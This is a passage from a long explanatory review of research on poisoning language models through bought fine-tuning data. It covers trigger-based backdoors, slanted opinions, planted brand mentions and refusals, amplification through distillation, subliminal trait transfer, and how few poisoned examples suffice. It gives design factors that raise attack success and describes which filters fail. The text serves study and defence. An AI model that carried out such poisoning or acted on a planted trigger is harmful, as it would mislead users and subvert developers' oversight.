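| 130 | 67% | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| 260 | 50% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 390 | 40% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 520 | 33% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

The loss formula roughly predicts the Biden results. If a model cannot tell which questions come from the attacker, it minimizes its loss by giving slanted answers as often as the training examples on that topic do. Two thirds of 44.5% is 29.7%, half is 22.3%, and a third is 14.8%, all close to the measured values. The planted line of code became less frequent more quickly than the formula predicts.

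The poison share of the whole training set was the same in every row, so it is a poor guide to the strength of such an attack. If fifty people write about a subject, the other forty-nine dilute one contractor's poisoned examples. Nothing dilutes them when that contractor writes everything the developer has on an obscure tax rule or a rare disease, and buyers look for specialists on the subjects where they have little data.

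### A planted line of code

The virtual prompt in the coding attack was an instruction to insert a harmless print statement somewhere in any Python program. With 520 poisoned examples, the line appeared in 39.6% of the model's answers to 164 standard programming problems, and it never appeared in the unpoisoned model's answers. The poisoned model solved slightly more of the problems (12.8% against 9.8%), so a test of coding ability would not have revealed the attack. In Java, which the attack did not target, the line appeared in 3.0% of answers.

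This instruction was harder to plant than an opinion. It had no effect until the poison share reached 0.5%, or about 260 examples, whereas 26 were enough to change the opinion the model expressed about Biden. The poisoned model also fell well short of the teacher model, which inserted the line 95.7% of the time when shown the instruction. Yan and colleagues offer several reasons. The line had nothing to do with the task, and it could go anywhere in a program, which left the model without a stable pattern to copy. The training examples also involved writing whole programs, while the test problems involved completing unfinished ones.

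### What a quality filter catches

A slanted answer is a slightly worse answer to the question as the user asked it, so Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT score the accuracy of every training example from 0 to 5 and discarded those below a threshold. For four of the seven attacks, this reduced the planted behaviour to about the level of an unpoisoned model. The numbers of surviving examples, calculated here from the shares Yan and colleagues published, explain why the filtering worked less well for the other three.

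| Attack | Poison share after filtering | Poisoned examples left, out of 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 0.03% | 3 |
| Line of code | 0.07% | 6 |
| Positive about OpenAI | 0.13% | 12 |
| Negative about Biden | 0.15% | 14 |
| Negative about abortion | 0.70% | 64 |
| Positive about abortion | 0.90% | 83 |
| Positive about Biden | 1.14% | 106 |

The filter, which used ChatGPT to rate examples for accuracy, kept about 20% of the examples that flattered Biden and about 18% of the clean data. It was no better against that attack than discarding examples at random, because a favourable account of a politician can be entirely accurate.

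The filter also removed more than 80% of the training set, leaving about 9,200 examples. Although it succeeded against the other four attacks, it does not work against every later one. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) presents a way to steer sentiment, in a dataset as large as Alpaca's, that can survive defences applied to the data.

Yan and colleagues also tried leaving the data unchanged and adding a request for accurate, unbiased answers to every prompt. This had almost no effect on Alpaca's slanted opinions, but it cut the poisoned GPT-3.5's negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the normal rate.

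### A type of task as the trigger

In the Biden attack, the trigger is the topic of a request. In *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the type of task. The poisoned model inserts a chosen word, such as the name of a country, into the poems it writes, whatever their titles, but not into other work.

The training set had 1,000 clean examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, and 10 poisoned examples from a task that the clean data did not cover. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned responses, and a second model scored how naturally the planted word fitted in. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion weights, using LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. Each model then wrote 500 test pieces, and a piece counted as a success if the planted content appeared in it at least once.

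For poems of medium length, the success rate averaged 38.8% across all models and designs. Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70% with the design that worked best on them, and the highest rate was 91.5%. Spillover to other tasks averaged 0.47%. Scores on three standard tests of general ability changed by an average of one percentage point, and some rose.

The 70% figure reflects only the best of 16 designs for each model. The best designs for the 12 models average about 80%, twice the mean for all designs. Some of that gap is due to chance, since repeating a run with different data samples changed the results for a few designs by more than ten points. An attacker who knew which designs tend to work could beat the average, but might not reach the maximum on a particular developer's model.

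The choice of task matters as much. Expanding a summary into a story gave an average success rate of 22.0%, and writing a narrative around given facts gave 12.3%. Sun and colleagues think the poem task was the most vulnerable because a title of about three words leaves the writer free to include almost anything.

All three tasks are creative writing, which Sun and colleagues chose because a stray country or year can pass unnoticed there but would stand out in a calculation or a multiple-choice answer. Some of this poison would be conspicuous even in a poem, because the fixed words appeared in capital letters in the training examples, in some designs five times. The results therefore show that a task can act as a trigger, but they don't give a success rate for legal or medical work.

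### Four design factors

Sun and colleagues varied four features of the poisoned examples, including how many times the planted content appeared in each response. Increasing the number of mentions from one to five raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7% when the attacker planted a fixed word, and from 21.1% to 50.4% when the attacker planted a category. Each extra mention adds a term to the loss that rewards the same behavior.

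The second factor was whether the design used a fixed word or a category, and the third was the type of content. A fixed design always used the same item, such as "1997" or "Guatemala", while a category design used any year since 1970 or any country in Central America. Which design worked better depended on the type of content. With five mentions, the category design succeeded 77.9% of the time for years, 59.4% for countries, 51.4% for birds and only 12.7% for male pop singers. The fixed design did much better for singers, at 50.4%, but worse for years, at 64.5%. The category design's advantage for years may come partly from the scoring, because any of 56 years counted as a success, while only 1997 counted in the fixed design.

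The category results are also the best evidence that a model can infer a rule from a few examples. The ten poisoned examples about years contained seven different years. After training, the models used 39 different years on average, and 82% of these appeared in none of the poisoned examples, so the models had learned to mention years in general. With singers, however, they mostly repeated the two or three names in the training data.

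The last factor was the length of the response. With a single mention of a fixed word, the average success rate was 33.7% for responses of about 100 words, 26.0% for 500 and 11.4% for 1,000. In a long response, one planted word contributes a tiny part of the loss, and the other words change the weights in other ways. *Localize-and-Detect*, a follow-up study by Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), confirmed this dilution. The success rate rose when they shortened the poisoned responses but kept every planted mention.

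The planted word's position also affects the success rate. For one model and 1,000-word pieces, placing the word in the first fifth of every poisoned response raised the rate from 13.2% to 45.6% for 1997 and from 15.4% to 55.6% for Guatemala. Placing it in the last fifth helped less. Sun and colleagues also attribute this effect to dilution, but the word made up the same tiny part of the response wherever it appeared. A more likely reason is that a consistent position gives the model a pattern to learn. If the word can appear anywhere, ten examples provide little evidence about any one place. This matches Yan and colleagues' explanation of why a line of code was hard to plant.

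### How the developer's training settings change the result

When Sun and colleagues trained three of the models to predict the prompts as well as the responses, the average success rate fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. Part of each training step now went to learning the prompts, which contained no planted content, so the planted words had less influence on the weights. The benefit varied widely, with the rate falling from 37.1% to 4.4% for a Qwen model but only from 33.5% to 26.3% for a Gemma model. Honest responses lose influence in the same way, so a developer who tried this would need to check that the model still learned its ordinary tasks well enough.

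Training all the weights instead of using LoRA seemed to offer even better protection, with the attack's average success rate at 4.7% compared with 43.1% for LoRA. But full training also used a tenth of LoRA's learning rate, which could explain the difference. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea later trained 72 poisoned models in full at different learning rates, with up to 50 poisoned examples each. Sixteen models, all trained at the higher learning rate, showed the planted behaviour at least 60% of the time, so full training alone is not a reliable defence.

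### How precisely the model learns the task

The follow-up study also makes the low spillover less reassuring. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea trained 108 poisoned versions of a Llama model, using 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples, and tested them on 141 kinds of writing task. In 23 of the models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses to some task other than the target. For example, a model poisoned to mention 1997 in one task also mentioned it when generating stories. The mean of 0.47% in *PoisonForge* came from a broad mixture of other tasks, and such an average can hide heavy spillover into one closely related task.

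The attack depended partly on the wording of the instruction, not only on the task. When Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea rephrased the test instructions so that they shared no four-word sequence with the originals, the median success rate fell from 59% to 47%. Real users phrase the same request in many ways, so an attack that often succeeds with the original wording would succeed somewhat less often in practice.

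Sun and colleagues report that unpoisoned models never mentioned the planted content in the unrelated tasks, but they don't report how often those models mentioned it in poems. In the follow-up study, an unpoisoned Llama model used the word "birds" in verse, so some of the apparent successes with birds may be ordinary poetry.

A developer has the model from before and after fine-tuning, so it can compare the two to search for this kind of backdoor. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea first compared the two models' next-token probabilities on the 141 tasks and picked the three with the largest differences. They then looked for words that recurred in the new model's responses to those tasks but never appeared in the old model's. This identified the target task in 45 of the 53 models where the attack worked at least 60% of the time, and it raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models. The first step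 also identified the right topic or type of request in 10 of 11 tests on models with virtual prompts.

However, the search covers only the tasks on the auditor's list. When the list left out the target task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

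## What changes when a language model writes the answers?

Language models wrote most of the poisoned answers in the attacks on topics and tasks, including the slanted answers about Biden and the poems that mention Guatemala. A contractor with a chatbot can use the same method to produce hundreds of fluent poisoned answers at little cost. Contractors who mean no harm and use a chatbot only to finish sooner could also pass a fault in the chatbot into the data.

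### Answers to a request that nobody sees

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the writing of poisoned demonstrations with a method called AutoPoison. The attacker takes an ordinary instruction, adds a sentence asking for the unwanted behaviour, and sends both to a capable model. The attacker then pairs the model's answer with the original instruction, without the added sentence. Yan and colleagues hid their virtual prompts in the same way but limited each one to a single topic or type of task. AutoPoison used instructions of every kind, so the behaviour has no trigger and can turn up in any answer.

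One attack planted mentions of McDonald's, and the other planted polite refusals of harmless requests, each with a plausible reason.

Shu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to write the poisoned answers. They poisoned 1% to 10% of a set of 52,000 demonstrations, or 520 to 5,200 examples, and trained three sizes of OPT, an open language model, with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights. The test instructions came from Dolly, a separate collection of 15,011 human-written examples, so they differed a good deal from the training instructions.

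For comparison, Shu and colleagues also made poisoned examples by hand, either inserting "at McDonald's" at a random place in an existing answer or replacing the answer with a stock apology.

With both methods, the poisoned models mentioned McDonald's more often as the share of poisoned examples rose, but AutoPoison had the larger effect, especially on bigger models. Shu and colleagues also tried an obscure restaurant name, a web address and a fictitious brand, and the fictitious brand worked best. The loss formula suggests that this is because a model gives an unknown name a very low probability, so each appearance in the training data produces a large correction.

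The AutoPoison study used GPT-3.5-turbo to count refusals, including only those that gave a reason. Models trained on AutoPoison's varied refusals invented suitable reasons for declining new requests. With a stock apology as the poisoned answer, reasoned refusals became rarer as its share of the training data rose, the opposite of what an attacker would want. But the measure favoured AutoPoison because the stock apology gives no specific reason. A model that had learned to repeat it every time would have scored zero.

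Shu and colleagues used three measures to compare the quality of the poisoned answers. Perplexity is lower for more predictable text, coherence measures how closely an answer's meaning matches its instruction, and MAUVE measures how closely a whole set of answers resembles the originals.

| Answers in the training data | Perplexity | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
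| Brand inserted by hand | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Brand mentioned by AutoPoison | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Stock apology | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Refusal by AutoPoison | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Inserting a brand phrase at a random place in an answer nearly doubles the perplexity, whereas a model told to mention McDonald's can build a sentence around the name. The hand-made brand mentions score better on the other two measures because they leave the rest of the original answer intact. A reviewer who had the original answers would notice AutoPoison's changes sooner, but most reviewers don't have them. AutoPoison's refusals are even more predictable than the clean answers, so a filter that removed unpredictable text would discard clean answers before these refusals.

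The comparison makes AutoPoison look better than it should in one respect, because a dishonest contractor would not insert a brand at random and could write a natural sentence without any help. The clean answers also came from GPT-4, so the table doesn't show how machine-written poison would look among answers by human experts.

Predictable text also helps the attacker because, Shu and colleagues argue, a model can learn it without much change to its general behaviour. Training acts mainly on the few surprising words, such as the brand. The largest OPT model wrote almost as fluently after training on 10% brand poison as after clean training, with a perplexity of 2.78 against 2.55. The poison's low loss would also help it get past the filter that Wan and colleagues tried.

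However, an attentive buyer would probably notice either attack. A search for names that recur in unrelated answers would quickly find McDonald's, and a buyer who ordered ideal answers would be unlikely to pay for refusals.

*Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents BrieFool, a method that gives model-written poison a more discreet trigger. The planted behaviour activates when the user sets a condition on the answer, such as asking for a short one. Users phrase such conditions in many ways, and a model trained on a few similar phrasings might not recognise the others.

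He and colleagues therefore collected many candidate phrasings and used a language model to map each one to a point in a space where similar sentences lie close together. They then repeatedly picked the candidate whose nearest already chosen neighbour was farthest away. This covers the range of phrasings with few examples and avoids near-duplicates. Finally, they kept the answers that best fitted the instructions paired with them. He and colleagues report a success rate of 94.3% on GPT-3.5-turbo. A competent reviewer would reject the planted behaviours, which were harmful answers to harmful questions and deliberately poor reasoning or writing. But selecting varied phrasings this way would work just as well with a planted behaviour that looked innocent.

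### How often people pass off a chatbot's work as their own

The best evidence comes from crowd work, in which people do small online tasks for small payments. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated an older summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such work. They used keystroke records and a program that detects machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

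*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimates that about 30% of workers used a language model to write summaries when they received no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model, and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. The summaries written with a model were good but resembled one another. Summaries from workers who were asked not to use a model contained fewer of the essential keywords. A buyer who pays for quality alone would therefore reward the people who use chatbots. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) describes undisclosed use as an increasingly recognised problem that countermeasures reduce but may not eliminate.

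These estimates are from 2023 and concern anonymous workers on short tasks, not the lawyers and doctors whom data suppliers recruit. The rate among specialists could be lower, because they have better pay to lose, or higher, because tasks that take hours are more tempting to hand to a chatbot and chatbots have become much better at them. Mercor considers the risk serious enough to monitor its contractors' computers for it.

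Chatbot use also weakens the protection that comes from honest contractors diluting a dishonest one's slant. If most contractors consult the same slanted chatbot, their answers will all have its slant.

### Poison that spreads from model to model

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a common way to make a small model that performs almost as well as a large one. A developer whose contractors paste in a chatbot's answers is distilling that chatbot without knowing it.

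*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who gets some of a supplier's contractors to plant poisoned demonstrations in the teacher's training set. The attacker has no access to the student. In the main experiment, the poisoned answers did what the user asked and also recommended a fictitious shop called Gibble.

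The teacher, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, trained on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. It then answered 5,000 questions from ten other tasks, and the student, a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, trained on those answers. A narrow attack used 25 poisoned demonstrations, all summaries of product reviews, and a broad attack used 50, spread over the student's tasks. Chaudhari and colleagues repeated both attacks with Qwen2 models, including pairs with a teacher and student from different families.

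| Teacher and student | Narrow attack: review summaries that promote the shop | Broad attack: promotion in tasks new to both models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B to Gemma 2B | 69.4% → 76.9% | 5.6% → 33.4% |
| Qwen 14B to Qwen 7B | 93.2% → 95.6% | 1.6% → 38.0% |
| Qwen 14B to Gemma 2B | 93.2% → 97.2% | 1.6% → 46.8% |
| Gemma 9B to Qwen 7B | 55.6% → 74.6% | 4.4% → 44.8% |

Each cell gives the teacher's rate first and the student's second. The narrow attack stayed within its task, with a spillover of at most 0.2%. Accuracy on a standard test of knowledge hardly changed in the main experiment.

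Chaudhari and colleagues describe the result of the broad attack as an amplification of 6.0 to 29.2 times. Including a variant that planted a link to a phishing site lowers the bottom of that range to 5.7. The largest figure comes from the third row, where the teacher promoted the shop in only 1.6% of its answers to new tasks. The students' rates vary much less, from 32.0% to 46.8%, so most of the spread in amplification comes from small differences between teachers that rarely showed the behaviour. Under the narrow attack, the student's increase is modest. It occurs in all four pairs, but in the Gemma pair it is smaller than the variation between training runs.

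Much of the amplification probably occurs because the student is trained on far more poisoned examples than the teacher. The teacher's 10,000 training examples included 50 poisoned ones. Under the broad attack, about 69% of the teacher's answers to the student's kinds of question then promoted the shop, which would put roughly 3,460 poisoned examples in the student's set of 5,000. Under the narrow attack, 25 planted summaries in the teacher's data became about 350 in the student's.

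The attacker also had an advantage that a real attacker might lack, because the teacher's clean data came from different tasks than the student's and so contained no honest review summaries to dilute the 25 poisoned ones.

The planted behaviour doesn't have to involve a fixed phrase. In another experiment, the teacher learned to set children's poems in the United States 76.0% of the time, and the student did so 89.0% of the time. A habit of recommending meat dishes rose from 46.8% in the teacher to 72.4% in the student. The student copied behaviour that was visible in the teacher's answers. Neither a shared origin nor LoRA can explain the transfer, because the two models came from different families and all their weights were trained.

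Automatic checks did not find the poison. The promotional answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1 for clean ones, and a language model that rated examples for bias gave both about the same scores. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest writing rules for each type of task, for example that the summary of a review must not recommend another product. A reviewer could easily apply such a rule, but the developer has to think of the right one first.

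An attacker could thus poison a popular chatbot through one supplier and reach a second developer through another supplier's contractors, who use the chatbot without knowing of the attacker. The effect would be weaker than in the experiment, where the student learned only from the poisoned teacher. If 30% of contractors used the poisoned chatbot and it promoted the shop in 70% of its review summaries, about 21% of the delivered summaries would promote the shop. Yan and colleagues found that a model adopts a slant roughly in proportion to the share of examples on a topic that carry it, so the second developer's model might promote the shop about as often.

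### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A person reading the training data can see a recommendation for a shop, but may not see every trait that a model's answers pass on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on another model's text can pick up that model's traits even when the text is unrelated to them, an effect they named subliminal learning.

In the researchers' best-known experiment, a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) told the teacher model that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that contained anything else. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that a student model trained on the lists named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Preferences also passed to students through code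 and reasoning traces on maths problems. When the teacher's behaviour was broadly harmful, the student picked up some of that behaviour, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

Inspecting the lists helps little. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell lists written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

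The original effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. One explanation is that a model's weights link unrelated words, so an instruction that makes "owl" more likely also slightly changes the probabilities of certain numbers. A student with the same weights has the same links, so learning to reproduce the altered numbers also makes it more likely to say "owl". A model with different weights links owls to different numbers, or to none.

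Researchers still disagree about the details. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity, which has roughly the same influence as the teacher's system prompt.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer even between different base models. *Phantom Transfer* reports stronger transfer through answers to ordinary instructions, after filters had removed every recognisable reference to the target. But later investigations, which Feng and colleagues summarise, found that these answers still contained faint traces of the preference. People and language models could often spot them by reading the data. Transfer between different models may therefore be a subtle form of the slanted answers that Yan and colleagues planted, rather than the effect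 seen with numbers.

### An uneven effect

Replications confirm the effect but suggest it is much less consistent. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained open models on 10,000 number lists for each preference. A Qwen model whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists from teachers that favoured those animals. Transfer was weaker through chess moves than through numbers, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect.

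*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a teacher model biased by a system prompt passed on its bias to a meaningful degree in only one of four models. More complex biases, such as the opinion that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer at all with this method.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on the training method. It was strongest when LoRA added a moderate number of weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues traced this peak to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate throughout, but smaller LoRA versions need a higher one. With the rate tuned for each size, the smallest version showed the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, it named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a model trained in full.

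Training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly once the data contained 500,000 different lists. Repeating the same 10,000 lists forty times did not make up for having fewer different ones. Subliminal learning can therefore happen without LoRA, but the risk is much lower for a developer who trains all the weights on a few thousand bought examples. Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rates that produced the strongest transfer, so an ordinary training run might transfer the preference less strongly.

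The dispute over LoRA does not affect another result from Nief and colleagues. In one test, they trained the student with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. The student named wolves 97.9% of the time with that prompt, but only 13.0% of the time without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. A test that omits the system prompt used in training could therefore miss a trait that users would later see.

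### Could it happen through a contractor?

Gisler and colleagues had the teacher reword sentences that someone else had written, as a contractor might ask a chatbot to do. This is closer to contractors' work than generating lists of numbers, which contractors do not sell. The teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Automatic checks removed any rewording that changed the meaning or contained words associated with the animal.

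After training on 10,000 rewordings of sentences unrelated to animals, the student of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the student of a neutral one. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, less than three points each for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points even when the reworded sentences claimed that dolphins are vicious or ugly.

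*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* describes a similar result for tigers, using a Llama 3.1 model and reworded general instructions. Nief and colleagues had found no transfer through numbers in Llama 3.1, so a model that seems immune to transfer through one kind of text may still be vulnerable to it through another.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a student model can also pick up traits more complicated than a harmless preference for an animal. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer general instructions, and removed anything related to counting or spelling, which left 11,000 examples. A student trained on these improved its letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a student of an ordinary teacher scored 26.6%. When they trained only the attention layers (the parts that relate words to one another) in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

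The number lists also passed on a backdoor. The teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. In a third experiment, training on lists from a teacher that cheated at chess raised the share of games in which the student tried to cheat from 10.9% to 58.3%.

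Bought data could not reproduce those last two experiments exactly, because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain far more information than the finished text. Dubiński and colleagues generated 4.5 million lists for a version of the backdoor that used text alone. Another skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, did not transfer through text; the students learned only the format of the answers.

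Subliminal learning would usually matter in a real purchase only if the contractors' chatbot shared a base model with the model in training. This could happen if the buyer makes a popular chatbot, since contractors who don't know who the client is may well use the client's own product. Enough of the data would also have to come from that chatbot. In these experiments, one teacher with one trait wrote all the student's fine-tuning data, whereas a delivery by many people with different tools and habits would probably contain a much weaker signal. A lone contractor who gave a chatbot a secret preference would have little hope of passing it on this way, and would be more likely to succeed by writing slanted answers.

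The more plausible danger is that a flaw in a developer's existing chatbot accidentally passes to its successor through bought data. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where data comes from and testing the model that wrote it, because reading the text may not reveal the flaw. A developer can do this for data it generates itself, but it is much harder when contractors hide which chatbot they used, or that they used one at all.

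## How few poisoned demonstrations are enough?

A contractor can deliver only a limited number of slanted answers, even with a chatbot's help. Earlier studies often measured poison as a percentage of the training set. If that percentage decides whether an attack works, a developer can protect itself by adding clean data. An attacker who needs 1% has to supply 10 examples for a set of 1,000 but 1,000 examples for a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues tested this by adding clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples the same. They found that the attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the percentage.

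### The same few examples in a larger set

For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion weights. They wanted it to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger, a phrase of three Latin-sounding words, and to refuse them otherwise. Each training set had three ingredients:

- harmless instructions with ordinary answers
- harmful questions with the trigger, each followed by an answer that complied
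- harmful questions without the trigger, each followed by a refusal

The sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Training lasted one epoch. The researchers trained five models for every combination of poison count and set size, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers complied. They then fitted an equation to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

Here β is the poison count and n is the size of the whole training set. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, and n has less and less influence. The equation gives these success rates, calculated here for three sizes of training set:

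| Poison count | 1,000 examples in all | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

With 30 poisoned examples, the poison share falls from 3% in the smallest set in the table to 0.03% in the largest, but the success rate falls by only four percentage points. An attacker who wants a 75% success rate needs about 26 poisoned examples in the smallest set and 29 in the largest. The amount of clean data makes a noticeable difference only when the attacker has barely enough poisoned examples.

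These rates are approximate. Souly and colleagues used a computer search to find a simple formula that fitted their data, and they warn that other formulas could fit about as well. The formula is not suitable for predicting what would happen in a set of ten million examples. It also never gives a rate above 86%, whereas one model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests. The same model complied with none of the harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and it ignored phrases resembling the trigger 93% of the time.

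That model had lost some of its general ability, but the poison does not seem to be the reason. It scored 75% on a set of easy science questions, down from 95% before fine-tuning, but a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples scored only 50%. The harmless part of the training data was evidently not good enough for a product. The experiment shows how a backdoor forms, but a developer would probably have rejected both models because of their lost ability.

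The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. They could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the size of the model or how the service trains it.

They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer general-knowledge questions in German when the trigger was present. The success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Most results for the largest set come from a single run, because each run was expensive.

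The published equation for this experiment, (2/n)^(0.9^β), does not match that description, because it reaches 80% at 32 to 37 examples. Rounding may be the cause, since an unrounded value of 0.94 in place of 0.9 would move the 80% mark to between 54 and 63 examples. The equations are more useful for showing how little n matters than for finding an exact threshold.

### The 250 documents belong to pretraining

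The paper's headline figure of 250 comes from separate experiments on pretraining. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed in documents where a trigger came before gibberish. For every model, 250 such documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

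Pretraining and fine-tuning follow the same pattern, but the figure of 250 does not apply to bought demonstrations. It comes from poisoned documents that resembled web pages, averaged 1,680 tokens each and planted a different behaviour. Far fewer examples were enough in fine-tuning.

### Why the count could matter

Training updates a model's weights after each batch of examples, using the average of their gradients. In the Llama experiment a batch had 32 examples, so each poisoned example supplied one thirty-second of an update, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples (about 31 updates) or 100,000 (3,125 updates). The extra clean examples in the larger dataset go into other batches, and they do little to undo what the model has learned about the trigger phrase, because none of them contains it. The total push towards the backdoor is therefore roughly the number of poisoned examples multiplied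 by the push from each.

Souly and colleagues suggest that the model also needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. They base this on an experiment that resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. The model needed more poisoned texts in total to learn the backdoor when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. A hundred poisoned texts in one batch produce a single update, while the same hundred spread evenly over ten batches produce ten updates, each of which can build on the one before.

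The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis. The effect appeared when poison made up 10% to 50% of a batch, far more than a real attacker could expect. If a developer shuffled 50 poisoned demonstrations into a set of 100,000, nearly all of them would land in different batches and so contribute to separate updates.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, the number needed to exceed 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. This change had a much larger effect than adding a hundred times as much data. The tests on Llama showed the same tendency, so the claim that 50 examples are enough holds only for particular training settings.

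### When the poison arrives

In all these results, the poisoned examples were scattered at random through the training set. Souly and colleagues also tried placing them, with the matching refusals, at the beginning or the end.

When the poisoned examples came at the end of training, 100 worked very well but 20 did not. The attack needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean ones than after 10,000. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but suspect that the earlier training moves the weights to a point from which the backdoor is harder to learn. Poisoned examples at the end were also much less effective if the learning rate fell steadily during training, as it does in many real training runs, because the last updates were very small.

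The paper gives conflicting accounts of what happens when the poisoned examples come at the start of training. One passage reports that 20 were enough to install the backdoor, but a caption describes this placement as mostly ineffective. Clean training afterwards gradually removes the backdoor, so the result may depend on how much clean training follows.

A contractor cannot control the order of training, but random shuffling gave the attacker the best results. A developer who trains on each supplier's delivery in a separate stage might get quite different results from those in the table.

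### The clean data that did not grow

The result also depends on which clean data the researchers added. In the Llama experiment, they always included as many refusals as poisoned examples. A set with 50 poisoned examples had 50 refusals, whether it contained 1,000 examples or 100,000, and only the number of harmless instructions grew. A model learns almost nothing from those instructions about how to treat a harmful question, so it is not surprising that adding more of them failed to weaken the backdoor.

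A developer's real safety data might include thousands of refusals. These would strengthen the habit of refusing, which might make the exception harder to learn. They would also teach the model more firmly to refuse when the trigger is absent, which could make the backdoor more precise. The matched design cannot separate these effects because the number of refusals always increased with the number of poisoned examples.

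The German experiment answers part of this objection. Its clean examples were the same kind of questions as the poisoned ones, answered in English, so the directly comparable clean data did grow a hundredfold, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples were still enough. But those clean questions did not contain the trigger phrase. Honest answers to questions with the trigger would directly contradict the backdoor, and neither experiment tested them.

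Whether such examples exist depends on the trigger. No honest contractor will type an invented Latin phrase, but many may write about a politician, a tax rule or a disease.

### When the share matters

As with the slant against Biden, a model that cannot tell poisoned examples from honest ones minimises its loss by copying their proportions. If β poisoned and h honest examples contain the trigger, it shows the planted behaviour at this rate:

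best-fitting rate = β / (β + h)

For a phrase that no honest contractor uses, h is zero and the best-fitting rate is 100%, however large the training set. The attack's success then depends on whether the model receives enough updates on the poison to approach that rate. The poison count, the learning rate and the number of epochs all affect this.

If the behaviour instead has no trigger and the attacker wants a brand to appear in answers of every kind, each clean answer that omits the brand counts towards h. The best-fitting rate then equals the poison share of the whole training set.

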